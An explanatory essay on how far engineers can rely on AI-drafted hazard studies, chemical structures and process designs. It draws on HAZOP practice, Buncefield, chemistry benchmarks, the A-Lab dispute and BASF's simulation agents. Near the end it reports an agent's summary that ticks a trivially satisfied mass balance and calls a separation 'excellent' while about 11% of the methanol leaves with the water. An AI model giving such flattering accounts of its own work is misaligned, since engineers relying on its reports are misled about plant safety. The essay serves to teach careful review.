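# How far experts should rely on AI-generated engineering and safety analyses

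## What AI now drafts for engineers, and what it means to rely on it well

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, now draft many of the documents engineers use to design industrial plants and judge whether they are safe. Suppose an engineer receives a hazard study for a chemical process that a model produced in about 20 minutes. It has about 200 rows, each listing something that could go wrong, its cause, its effect and any safeguards against it. The engineer has one eight-hour day to review the study, which allows an average of about 2.4 minutes per row if the engineer does nothing else.

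The figures of 200 rows and 20 minutes come from Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (2026), which describes a workflow they built at the Technical University of Denmark. The work is at an early stage; the university's programme for the *26th Nordic Process Control Workshop 2026* (2026) lists it among the posters. Industrial hazard studies to check the output against are scarce, so Liang and Sin did not validate the rows against industrial practice. They compared workflows with one another and drew on experts' qualitative judgement. They list hallucination (invented statements that read as fact) among the open problems, and they offer the output as a first draft so that engineers can spend less time writing and more time reviewing.

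Other developers set the same limit. In *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, the energy company Equinor describes a tool that simulates equipment failures and writes the results into a worksheet. Equinor calls this preparation for a human team, "not an automatic approval mechanism". *AI in chemical engineering* (Chew, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that generative AI is already used in documentation and safety workflows, but that fully automated hazard studies are still largely at the research stage. AI can therefore produce a draft quickly, but the person who receives it has to judge whether it is right.

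### The documents

A flowsheet describes a process as units (reactors, columns, heaters) and the streams between them. It comes with a mass balance, in which the mass entering each unit must equal the mass leaving plus the mass accumulating inside. The same rule applies to each component once reactions are accounted for. If 1,000 kg of feed enters a distillation column every hour and only 950 kg leaves, the other 50 kg is building up inside, leaking out, or due to an error in the figures.

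A piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) is the more detailed drawing. It shows the pipes, valves, pumps, gauges and control loops, so the reader can see which hardware contains the material, measures it and can stop its flow. Companies draw these diagrams differently, and Zhu et al. (2026) explain that software struggles with variations in symbols and drawing quality that an engineer resolves from context. An AI-drafted hazard analysis can therefore be based on a misread drawing.

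The hazard study is usually a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) set out the procedure. A team of about five to eight people, led by an experienced and independent chairperson, displays the P&ID and picks one pipe or vessel. The designer explains what it should do. The team then applies guide words such as "high", "low", "no" and "reverse" to flow, level, pressure or temperature, and asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the team records an action and who is responsible for it. Because the work is tedious, the guidelines recommend half-day sessions. A medium-sized plant can take about 40 of them, or some 120 person-days for a team of six, which is why a 20-minute AI draft is appealing.

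One complete row, for a petrol tank during filling, looks like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level in tank | Level gauge sticks, so the control room sees a constant reading | Petrol overflows through the roof vents, forms a vapour cloud and may explode | Independent high-level switch closes the inlet valves and sounds an alarm |

This accident happened at an oil depot in Hertfordshire in December 2005. *Buncefield*, the account by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes how the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3:05 in the morning while petrol kept flowing in. The tank began to overflow at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people.

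The safeguard column deserves attention because protection has to be independent of the thing that fails. Tank 912 had three level alarms, but all three took their reading from the gauge that had stuck, so none of them could sound. A draft row that listed "high-level alarm" as the protection against a stuck gauge would look reasonable but be wrong. The tank also had an independent switch, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position.

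### Relying on a draft

Reliance means acting on an AI output without redoing the work behind it. An engineer who copies a draft row into the final study is relying on it. If she first works out the row from the P&ID and then finds that the draft agrees, she isn't relying on the draft, and it has saved her little time. Drafts are meant to save engineers work, so some reliance is intended.

Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By that definition, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may get good results without relying on it appropriately, because they never judge whether its advice is correct.

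In engineering, calibrated reliance rises with the evidence that the output is right and falls with the harm an error would do. If the analysis has a wrong row about a pump that might run dry, the plant could lose a pump. An error about a petrol tank could do much more harm, so confidence in the model that is good enough for the pump is not good enough for the tank.

Experimenters usually measure reliance by having people answer a question, showing them the AI's answer, and counting how often they switch. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to correct them, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate of being misled rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. These rates probably do not carry over to a hazard draft, because an engineer reviewing 200 rows typically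 has no answer of their own before seeing the AI's, as a quiz team does. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even in experiments nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, and a review that starts from the draft has no first answer to compare.

Underreliance occurs among engineers too. In SA Instrumentation & Control's *Engineers, AI and the risk of cognitive surrender* (2026), a workshop leader describes sceptics who had judged the technology by their colleagues' poor output and saw no value in it. Some said that correcting a draft took longer than doing the job properly from the start. If they were right about the time, declining the draft was a sensible response to the effort of checking it and should not count as underreliance.

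Reviewing AI output does not guarantee that reliance on it is well calibrated. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) lists "checking that confirms only plausibility" alongside blanket trust and blanket rejection. The stuck-gauge alarm would pass such a check every time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it, makes such checks more likely. Many workplaces may not do even this much. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey by the vendor Tradesafe in which only 23% of safety professionals said that AI-generated safety documents get an independent review, though a vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact figure.

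### Wrong rows and missing rows

An error of commission is something wrong that is present in the output. The safety researcher John McDermid, in *Ethics and AI*, gives a clear case. He asked ChatGPT to write a RIDDOR report, the form on which British employers notify the authorities of serious workplace accidents, and the result contained a cause for the accident and a remedy already carried out, neither of which was in his prompt. Anyone who knew the accident would have spotted both. (The same experiments produced quite a good procedure for isolating a valve. McDermid would still have a competent engineer check it against the site's own rules, or use it only as a checklist.)

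An error of omission leaves out something that should be in the output, such as a hazard. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces major failures in AI-written hazard analyses for cars to missing context of this kind.

An engineer reading the draft closely will find a wrong row far more easily than a missing one, because a wrong row contains a claim that can be checked against a specific place on the P&ID. To notice that the draft omits petrol flowing backwards from the tank into the supply line, the engineer has to think of reverse flow unprompted and then search 200 rows to confirm that it is absent. Checking the rows the model did write, at 2.4 minutes each, takes the whole day and leaves no time to look for missing ones.

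HAZOP teams use guide words to prompt them to consider problems they might otherwise overlook. They apply the word "reverse" to every pipe, whether or not anyone in the room was worried about reverse flow. A reviewer who reads a finished worksheet from top to bottom loses that prompt.

Software engineers had the same difficulty with requirements documents. A group at the University of Maryland distinguished incorrect facts from omissions and other errors, and developed reading methods in which each reader takes the role of designer, tester, end-user or maintainer. The role gives readers expectations they would not get from the document. Someone reading the tank row as a maintainer would have reason to ask what state the high-level switch is in after a technician tests it, the question that mattered at Buncefield.

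In an independent check, the team takes one vessel, works through the guide words without looking at the draft, and then compares the two. If the team finds ten credible hazards and the draft contains seven of them, the draft has probably missed a good many elsewhere too. This is only a rough estimate of how much the draft misses, because ten hazards are a small sample and the team will miss some hazards too, but reading the draft alone could not provide it.

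### How many errors survive, and when to stop checking

The basic arithmetic of review is short:

undetected errors = number of items × error rate × (1 − detection probability)

Detection probability is the chance that a check finds an error that is present. If a 200-row draft has an error rate of 10% and the detection probability is 80%, the reviewer finds 16 of the 20 wrong rows, and four remain in the study that the plant will use.

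Both percentages are assumptions and may be optimistic. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of AI-written scenarios were semantically valid. At those rates, the same review would leave 25 to 32 invalid rows. As for detection, in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin planted a known number of faults in a software specification and gave it to nine inspection teams. The results confirmed earlier findings that formal inspections catch a low share of faults. A plant owner could use the same method by adding ten false rows to a draft and counting how many the reviewer finds.

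The formula also applies to missing rows, but the items are then all the hazards that should be in the study, and nobody knows how many there are. Suppose the draft above lacks ten hazards and reading it uncovers one in five of them. Eight gaps then remain, compared with four wrong rows, even though the draft began with twice as many wrong rows as gaps.

More checking is worthwhile as long as the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a second reviewer costs $1,000 for the day and, working independently, finds on average 80% of the four wrong rows that remain, or 3.2 errors. The review is then worth the cost if an undetected error does more than about $310 of harm on average. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same errors as the first, they will find fewer, and each error would have to do more harm to justify the cost.

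The rule is sound, but its inputs, such as the error rate, are hard to obtain. If 1% of the rows are wrong, the second reviewer finds an average of one error every three days, and the break-even harm is about $3,100. If 60% are wrong, it is about $50. The engineer can narrow the range by redoing a random sample of rows, but a small sample can miss a substantial error rate. If 26 of a draft's 200 rows were wrong, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. Sampling also can't show whether the draft left out rows it should have included.

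The expected harm from an undetected error is harder to estimate when the result could be a catastrophe. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011) puts the damage from that accident at more than $1.6 billion. If an error had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident on that scale, its expected harm would be $1,600, which would justify little more than a day of a second reviewer's time. At one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $160,000, which would justify months of work. Accidents this rare leave no record to show which probability is right. The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, and a firm that counted only such penalties would check far too little.

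The engineer can spend more time on the most serious hazards instead of giving every row the same 2.4 minutes. Under the New South Wales guidelines, the resources spent on a hazard should be in proportion to its seriousness, and formal safety standards apply the same principle through fixed levels of checking. The engineer should rank the vessels by what flammable or toxic material they hold and how much, not by the draft's consequence column, which is itself under review. One defensible split of the eight hours would be three hours working through the most dangerous vessels with a colleague and without the draft, four reviewing the draft's rows for those vessels, and one reviewing a random sample of the rest.

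Even a well-planned review catches some kinds of failure more easily than others. If a model produces a chemical structure that cannot exist, or a valid structure for the wrong compound, a chemist can find the error by checking the structure directly or against a database. Errors are harder to catch when someone uses a model beyond the data it was built on. McDermid asks how anyone would know that an algorithm tuned at one plant will bring the same benefits, and no new hazards, at another with a different layout. The output can look equally certain at both plants, so the reviewer has to know the model's applicability domain, the range of inputs over which tests have shown it to be accurate. Some risks are not represented in the model at all. A P&ID of Tank 912 could show the high-level switch but not that the padlock was missing, and no amount of time would have let a reviewer discover that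 from the drawing and the worksheet alone.

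## Chemical structures that are invented, or are not the compound asked for

A chemical structure is one of the easiest parts of an AI draft to check, because free software can test it in a fraction of a second. But a structure can pass the quickest tests and still be a different compound from the one the engineer asked for. Anything the engineer looks up from that structure, such as the boiling point or the right protective gloves, will be for the wrong compound, even if the model makes no further mistake.

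### How a molecule becomes a line of text

Chemists and their software often exchange molecular structures as SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) strings. A string lists the atoms in the order a reader would meet them by following the bonds. Aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Each C is a carbon atom, each O an oxygen atom, and "=" a double bond. Parentheses enclose a side branch. The lower-case letters are carbons in a benzene ring, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close it. The string leaves out the hydrogens because carbon forms four bonds, and hydrogen fills any that the other atoms leave free.

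A language model writes a SMILES string as it writes a sentence, by choosing fragments that are likely to follow the earlier ones. This procedure doesn't count bonds, so the model can produce an impossible molecule. In `CC(=O)(C)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, the extra branch `(C)` gives a carbon atom five bonds.

A string can also obey all the rules and describe a molecule that nobody has reported making. A chemist looking for new drugs may want that, but if a draft presents the molecule as a solvent the plant can buy, the solvent is invented.

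The hardest mistake to see is a real compound under the wrong name. For example, `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(cc1)C(=O)O` is the para isomer of aspirin, a different substance that is not the painkiller. It has the same formula as aspirin, C9H8O4, and the same molecular mass, about 180, and its string differs from aspirin's only by one pair of parentheses. The two groups attached to the ring are on opposite sides in the para isomer, but on neighbouring carbons in aspirin.

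Some evidence suggests that models respond more to how a string is written than to the molecule it represents. One molecule has many valid SMILES strings, depending on which atom the writer starts from. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked OpenAI's o3-mini how many bonds separate two marked atoms. Its accuracy fell by about 40% when they rewrote the strings for the same molecules with the atoms in random order.

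### Six checks, from cheapest to most expensive

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | The para isomer, offered as aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and valence | Open rings, atoms with too many bonds | Any possible molecule that is the wrong one | Passes |
| Formula and mass | Missing or extra atoms | Isomers, which have the same atoms in a different arrangement | Passes |
| Name-to-structure conversion by a fixed program | A structure that does not match its systematic name | A wrong name with a structure to match | Fails |
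| Registry lookup | Unrecorded compounds, names on the wrong structure | Errors in the registry and gaps in it | Fails, if the reader compares the names |
| Hazard data for that exact compound | Precautions copied from a similar compound | Hazards that nobody has tested for | Leads to a different data sheet |
| Laboratory measurement | A bottle whose contents do not match the label | Differences the instrument cannot detect | Depends on the instrument |

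Passing the validity test is weak evidence that a structure is right. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote molecules from descriptions in words. ChemDFM-R-14B, a model trained on chemistry, wrote valid molecules 97.6% of the time, but their similarity to the correct ones was only 0.68, on a scale where identical molecules score 1.

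Name conversion is the first check that separates the two isomers. OPSIN, a free program, applies the naming rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) and always returns the same structure for the same name. It converts "2-acetoxybenzoic acid" to aspirin and "4-acetoxybenzoic acid" to the para isomer. The engineer should take the name from a purchase order or a label, not from the draft, because a model that has confused the isomers may write the wrong name with the wrong structure to match, and the check would then miss the error.

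Finding the draft's structure in a registry such as PubChem proves only that the compound exists, because the para isomer has its own entry. The engineer has to start from the intended compound's name or registry number, retrieve its structure, and use a program to compare it with the structure in the draft.

Mistaking one compound for another can also be dangerous outside the laboratory. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025), a set of tests for models that might assist emergency crews, includes the example question "What is the SMILES format for C4H10O?" and gives tert-butyl alcohol as the answer. But seven structures share that formula, and one of them is diethyl ether, which boils at about 35°C and can form explosive peroxides in storage. Someone who handled ether by the data sheet for tert-butyl alcohol would miss the peroxide warning.

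Measurement costs the most, and what it can find depends on the instrument. A mass spectrometer would give a molecular mass of 180 for either isomer. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) would distinguish them, because the ring hydrogens of aspirin are in four different chemical environments and those of the para isomer are in only two.

The software checks are easy enough to run on every structure in a draft, so nobody needs to rely on spot checks. Laboratory work makes sense when someone will make or use the compound and a mix-up could do harm.

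### How often models get structures right

Runcie and colleagues point out that many chemistry benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, which a model can often answer by elimination. Their own benchmark, ChemIQ, has 816 questions that require a written answer, and they gave the models no outside software. In one task, the models had to write the IUPAC names of 100 drug-like molecules from their SMILES strings. They accepted any name that the program OPSIN converted back into the right molecule. GPT-4o named none of them correctly. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering did better. o3-mini reached 29% at its highest setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 35% to 44%.

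In its medium and high settings, o3-mini correctly named about 80% of a set of benzene rings with six different groups attached, but only about 20% on naphthalene and quinoline, which have fused rings (two rings that share a side). A reviewer with little time should therefore check fused rings first, whatever the size of the molecule.

Scores also depend heavily on what counts as correct. In *Chem-R* (2025), which scores by exact match, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 1% of names right when starting from SMILES. The molecules were different too, so the stricter marking may not explain the whole gap. The model scored 33% when converting names to SMILES.

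Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 30 short questions about recognising structures, taking eight answers to each question from every model. Given a compound's common name, such as quinine, the models wrote the correct IUPAC name 44.5% to 78.8% of the time and the correct SMILES string 29.4% to 56.6% of the time. Chemical databases and drawing software answer such questions almost perfectly.

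In the same study, the reasoning models correctly answered about 90% of 20 questions about chemical properties. A model can therefore describe a compound accurately but give the wrong structure for it, so an engineer should not treat a good description as evidence that the structure is correct. Even at the best SMILES score, about nine structures in a table of 20 would be wrong.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday industrial chemicals. *ChEmREF* includes a task of converting between IUPAC names, formulas, SMILES and InChI (another text notation) for 100 substances from the guidebook that American emergency crews carry. Six older models averaged 91.7% accuracy. GPT-4o scored 92.4%, although it had failed on every drug-like molecule in ChemIQ. The most likely explanation is that the guidebook's chemicals are mostly small and well known, so they appeared many times in the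 models' training data.

The arithmetic gives some support to this. Three of the 12 conversions start from a formula, which often fits several compounds. Even with no mistakes on the other nine, the models must have scored about 67% on these three to reach the average. Some formulas have only one sensible answer, but a model that often picks the expected compound from an ambiguous formula is probably recalling a familiar one. Recall fails when the drum contains a less familiar compound with the same formula.

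Accuracy fell to 60.5% on conversions to or from common names, including some that started from the four-digit UN numbers on hazard placards. Surana and colleagues note that people at an accident mostly communicate using these names and numbers. GPT-4o did best, with 68.0%.

These results do not establish the error rate of the newest models. Scores rose quickly between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, and later models may well do better. Training on chemistry also helps. In the *Chem-R* comparison, a small model trained for chemical reasoning correctly named 51% of the molecules, close to the 55% of STOUT, a specialist converter. But the simplest improvement is to have the model pass the compound's name to conversion software or a database instead of writing the structure from memory. The main remaining risk is then that it passes the wrong name.

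### The laboratory that announced 41 new compounds

The last check in the table is measurement, which a laboratory can also automate. The best-known attempt led to a dispute that lasted more than two years.

In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly stable. Machine-learning models proposed recipes from the published literature, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products. If less than half of a product was the target, another algorithm suggested a new recipe. The original version of the paper, titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

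A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. An instrument shines X-rays on a powder and records the angles at which they scatter most strongly, called peaks. These angles depend on how the atoms are arranged. Two machine-learning models matched the peaks to known and predicted crystals. A program then adjusted the proposed crystal structure until the pattern calculated from it fit the measured one as closely as possible, a process called Rietveld refinement.

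Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Their main objection was that the predictions left out disorder, in which two metals share the same positions in a crystal at random. Real crystals are often disordered, but the database of predictions contained only ordered versions, in which each element has its own positions, because the calculations cannot handle a position that is part one element and part another. An ordered and a disordered crystal can have the same formula, so checking the composition cannot tell them apart.

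The magnesium nickel oxide Mg3NiO4 is the clearest example. If the metals were ordered as predicted, the diffraction pattern should show an additional peak at about 21.1 degrees, but it doesn't. The measured atomic spacing matches that of a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides in the same proportions, and chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

For some of A-Lab's targets, X-ray diffraction could hardly have shown whether the lab had made the intended compound. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have nearly the same number of electrons, so swapping them barely changes the diffraction pattern. A-Lab reported a lead-tin-antimony oxide as new on the basis of such a pattern, but Leeman and colleagues matched it to a disordered compound known since the 1980s.

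Some of the automated fits were simply bad. Leeman and colleagues examined 36 syntheses that A-Lab had classed as full successes and found very poor fits in 18, some of which missed strong peaks altogether. In 24 they found no evidence for the predicted order although a disordered version was already known. In eight, the structure used for the fit was not the one predicted, and three compounds were already on record. (Some had more than one of these problems.)

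They also criticised the testing method, which looked for confirmation that the target was present and gave too little attention to other explanations. The pattern for one supposed new oxide of barium, zirconium and tin fitted better as a mixture of two unreacted starting materials and two known compounds. Before claiming a new material, a chemist should try to explain the pattern with all the known compounds that could have formed in the furnace. A later program, *Dara* (2025), automatically compares several candidate explanations for one pattern.

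Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the Berkeley group, had answered the first public criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he supplied more data and argued that it confirmed the syntheses. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also conceded that a person could do a better refinement.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in 2026 with an *Author Correction*. They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes. They confirmed 36 of these and called the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title no longer includes the word.

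Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful synthesis. Szymanski and colleagues count any synthesis that yields an ordered or partially disordered version of the target, so a disordered compound known for decades can qualify. By that definition, the robots made most of their targets, which is useful in itself. But the claim that mattered to other chemists was that dozens of the compounds were new, and Szymanski and colleagues do not defend it in their correction. The two groups also still disagree about some of the evidence. Szymanski and colleagues say that each of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily only if the target is included, whereas Leeman and colleagues explained several of them with known compounds.

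Reanalysing the same X-ray diffraction patterns more carefully cannot recover information they don't contain. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore calls for independent measurements of a different kind as well. Neutron diffraction, for example, can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, have since tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 met both conditions, and ten formed disordered versions. Predictions can be much more accurate within a single, well-understood chemical family. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite another group that made 15 of 16 compounds predicted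 within one such family.

A model that estimates the risk of disorder from the formula alone is an easy way to screen targets before synthesis. It gave all three successful compounds a probability of disorder of 0.20 or less, but it gave equally low values to several targets that broke up into mixtures, so it would prevent only some wasted syntheses.

Human experts can also mistake a known compound for a new one. Di Gianluca and colleagues had screened out known compounds mainly by the databases' own labels. A later, more thorough literature search showed that other chemists had already reported three of the compounds the team had made. One of these, YSnCu, was in the standard database of known crystals all along, but the database of predictions labelled it "theoretical".

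## Process designs and mass balances: BASF's flowsheet agents

An engineer has to check a drafted process design against physical laws, starting with conservation of mass. A chemist can compare a drafted structure with a database entry, but no database holds the right answer for a plant that hasn't been built. Software can run the simplest physical checks on every stream in seconds, but a design that passes them can still be unworkable.

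The chemical company BASF has tried giving the drafting to AI. Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, describe two agents, which are language models that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out. One agent designs the process, using tools that calculate how mixtures boil and writing Python scripts to work out the mass balances. It then passes a unit-by-unit plan to the other agent, which builds a model of the process in Chemasim, BASF's in-house process simulator, runs it and corrects errors. The simulator solves the equations for all the units in a flowsheet, and the simulation has converged when it finds flows, temperatures and compositions that satisfy every equation.

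Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Chemasim has its own input language with German keywords. Very little of it is public, so language models have had almost no exposure to it in training. The BASF team put the technical documentation and some commented examples into the prompt rather than retraining the model. Recent models then usually wrote valid input on the first attempt, while older models regularly made substantial errors.

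The modelling agent follows rules that the team wrote. It adds one unit, runs the simulation, and saves the result as the starting point for the next run. Simulators often fail to converge from a poor starting point, so the design agent's flow estimates are useful even when approximate.

### Three designs

In the first example, the plant makes 1,000 kg/h of ethylbenzene from ethylene and benzene. The prompt supplied the chemistry, including the reactor temperatures and the share of ethylene that ends up in a by-product, diethylbenzene. The agent had to arrange the equipment. It placed two distillation columns, which separate mixtures by boiling point, after the reactor. The first column returns unused benzene to the reactor. The second separates the product from the by-product, which another reactor turns back into ethylbenzene. The simulated flows agreed closely with the agent's estimates.

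After the team added one instruction, to keep strictly to the reaction conditions, the modelling agent stopped setting a fixed feed of fresh benzene and let the simulator calculate it from the required ratio. With a fixed feed, the plant may take in slightly more benzene than it consumes. Because unused benzene is recycled, the surplus has almost no way out, and the recycle flow can grow very large.

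The design also has a small temperature margin. The prompt set a limit of 120°C at the bottom of each column. Diethylbenzene boils at 112.9°C at the chosen pressure of 0.12 bar, but at 119.1°C at 0.15 bar. In a real column, the pressure is higher at the bottom than at the top because the vapour loses pressure as it rises, and an extra 0.03 bar would use up nearly the whole margin. A reviewer should ask whether 0.12 bar is the pressure at the top or the bottom.

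The second example involves an azeotrope, a mixture whose vapour has the same composition as the liquid, so boiling doesn't separate its components. An azeotrope's composition often changes with pressure, so pressure-swing distillation uses two columns at different pressures. Given a mixture of n-propanol and benzene, the agent ran the first column at 1 bar, with pure propanol leaving at the bottom and a mixture close to the azeotrope at the top. The second column runs at a higher pressure, where the azeotrope contains more propanol. The mixture from the first column now has more benzene than the azeotrope, so the second column can separate pure benzene from it. The rest returns to the first column.

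The agents also produced a converged design for separating acetone and chloroform, whose azeotrope changes much less with pressure, but the plant would waste a great deal of energy. The second column needed 120 stages and a reflux ratio of 40, which means that it condenses and sends back 40 kg for every kilogram leaving at the top. The flow returning to the first column was more than three times the feed. Engineers commonly prefer to separate this pair by adding a solvent, but the agent could use only the components already in the model.

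In the third example, the agent had to separate water from 1,4-dioxane, a solvent, without changing the pressure. It could add either benzene or dimethyl carbonate to help the water boil off. The vapour then condenses into two layers, one mostly water and the other mostly the added liquid, which goes back to the distillation column. The agent chose benzene because it separates from water more cleanly.

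Benzene causes cancer in humans, but the agent could not take this into account because the team had replaced all component names with letters to stop the model from recalling published designs. A reviewer who checked only the flows would also have no reason to object to the benzene.

The team then asked for a version with lower operating costs. The agent added a column to remove much of the water first, which Schäfer and colleagues expect to cut the energy demand by more than 60%. When they asked what it would do if it could change the pressure, it strongly favoured pressure-swing distillation, which needs no benzene. The pressure restriction in the original prompt had led the agent to use benzene, a carcinogen. An engineer reviewing an AI-drafted design should therefore also read the prompt and check whether each restriction in it is necessary.

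### Where the agents failed

The system failed on two harder separations. Published designs separate water and pyridine by adding toluene, but the agent never proposed this. For a mixture of propanol, benzene and toluene, a workable design would add extra benzene. Even after a hint, the agent added extra toluene and planned to remove all the toluene at the bottom of the first column, which the mixture's boiling behaviour does not allow.

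The modelling agent could not fix a plan of this kind. Schäfer and colleagues report that it cannot yet handle cases where a balance does not close or a separation is impossible. It can send problems back to the design agent, but the team barely used this feature. They recommend giving the agents software that tests whether a separation is feasible, and they do not rely on future models working without it.

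The paper presents worked examples but gives no success rate, so a reviewer cannot use it to estimate how many errors to expect in the next design. In these examples, the agents' arithmetic was good on familiar problems, and they made their worst mistakes when choosing the separation.

### A balance worked by hand

Schäfer and colleagues illustrate Chemasim's language with a column that separates methanol from water. The feed is 50,000 kg/h, of which 82% by mass is methanol, or 41,000 kg/h. The top product (the distillate, D) should be 99% methanol, and the bottom product (B) should contain no more than 0.01%. Two balances fix both flows:

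total: D + B = 50,000

methanol: 0.99 D + 0.0001 B = 41,000

Replacing B in the second line with 50,000 − D gives 0.9899 D = 40,995, so D is about 41,413 kg/h and B about 8,587 kg/h.

Now suppose a draft keeps the same purities but gives the flows as 41,000 and 9,000 kg/h.

| kg/h | Feed | Products in the draft | Products in the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
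| Methanol | 41,000 | 40,591 | 41,000 |
| Water | 9,000 | 9,409 | 9,000 |

The total mass balances exactly, but the products contain about 409 kg/h less methanol and 409 kg/h more water than the feed. The mistake is easy to make because the feed contains 41,000 kg/h of methanol and 9,000 kg/h of water, so a perfect separation would give these product flows. BASF's design agent assumes a perfect separation for its first estimates. The paper's example starts the simulation with a bottom flow of 9,000 kg/h, then replaces that figure with the required purities. The error arises only if the old flows stay in a table beside the new purities.

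If operators held the bottom flow at 9,000 kg/h and the distillate at 99%, the water leaving the column would contain about 4.6% methanol instead of 0.01%. Over a year of 8,000 operating hours, about 3,300 tonnes of methanol, which is toxic and flammable, would go to a water treatment plant designed to receive about 7 tonnes.

A simulator would not produce this error, because once the user fixes two quantities for this column, the software calculates the rest, so flows and purities always agree. The error can arise in tables and reports that a person or a language model writes afterwards. A spreadsheet can check every row for each component with little effort, so nobody needs to rely on the draft's own figures.

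### A design that balances and cannot work

A draft design might use one ordinary distillation column at atmospheric pressure to separate 10,000 kg/h of a mixture that is half ethanol and half water by mass. It lists 5,020 kg/h of 99.5% ethanol at the top and 4,980 kg/h of water with 0.1% ethanol at the bottom. The total, ethanol and water balances all close, with 4,995 kg/h of ethanol leaving at the top and 5 kg/h at the bottom.

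No such column can exist, because ethanol and water form an azeotrope at about 95.6% ethanol by mass, and a column fed with a weaker mixture cannot get past it. Extra stages or more reflux only bring the product closer to that limit. At best, the distillate would carry about 230 kg/h of water instead of the 25 kg/h in the draft. Checking the mass balances cannot reveal this error, because they only cover what goes in and out. To find it, the engineer has to know or look up how the mixture boils.

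The two examples suggest an order for the checks, from the cheapest to the most demanding:

1. **Total balance.** Checking it for each unit and for the whole plant finds missing streams and mistyped flows.
2. **Component balance.** This finds losses that the total hides, such as the missing methanol. It also tests the feeds to a reactor: in BASF's first example, 1,000 kg/h of ethylbenzene needs at least 264 kg/h of ethylene and 736 kg/h of benzene, however the designer arranges the loops inside the plant.
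3. **Energy balance.** The heat supplied, plus the heat the feed brings in, should equal the heat removed plus the heat the products carry away.
4. **Phase behaviour.** The mixture has to boil, condense or form layers as the design requires, at the stated temperature and pressure.
5. **Operability.** People have to be able to start the plant, control it and stop it safely.

A program can run the first three on a complete set of stream data. The last two need property data and experience, so the reviewer should spend most of their time on those.

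### Running the checks on another agent's design

Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected Claude Sonnet 4.0 to a commercial simulator, AVEVA Process Simulation. In one test, they gave it a short prompt like one a beginner might write, asking for a model of a process to separate 10 kg/s of an equimolar mixture of methanol and water. The agent chose the equipment and most of the settings. A person connected the units and switched the distillation column to its rigorous calculation, a step that often causes convergence problems.

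In its summary, the agent put a tick beside the total mass balance (5.68 + 4.32 = 10.0 kg/s). The tick adds no information, because a converged simulation in this software always satisfies the mass balance. The agent also called the separation excellent, with 99.49% methanol at the top and 89.68% water at the bottom.

The component balance gives a different impression. The feed contains about 6.4 kg/s of methanol, of which 5.66 leaves at the top and 0.73 at the bottom. The figures close, but about 11% of the methanol, more than 2,600 kg/h, is leaving with the water. (The percentages count molecules, which the summary did not state. A reader who took them for percentages by mass would find more methanol leaving than entering, and would go looking for an error that isn't there.)

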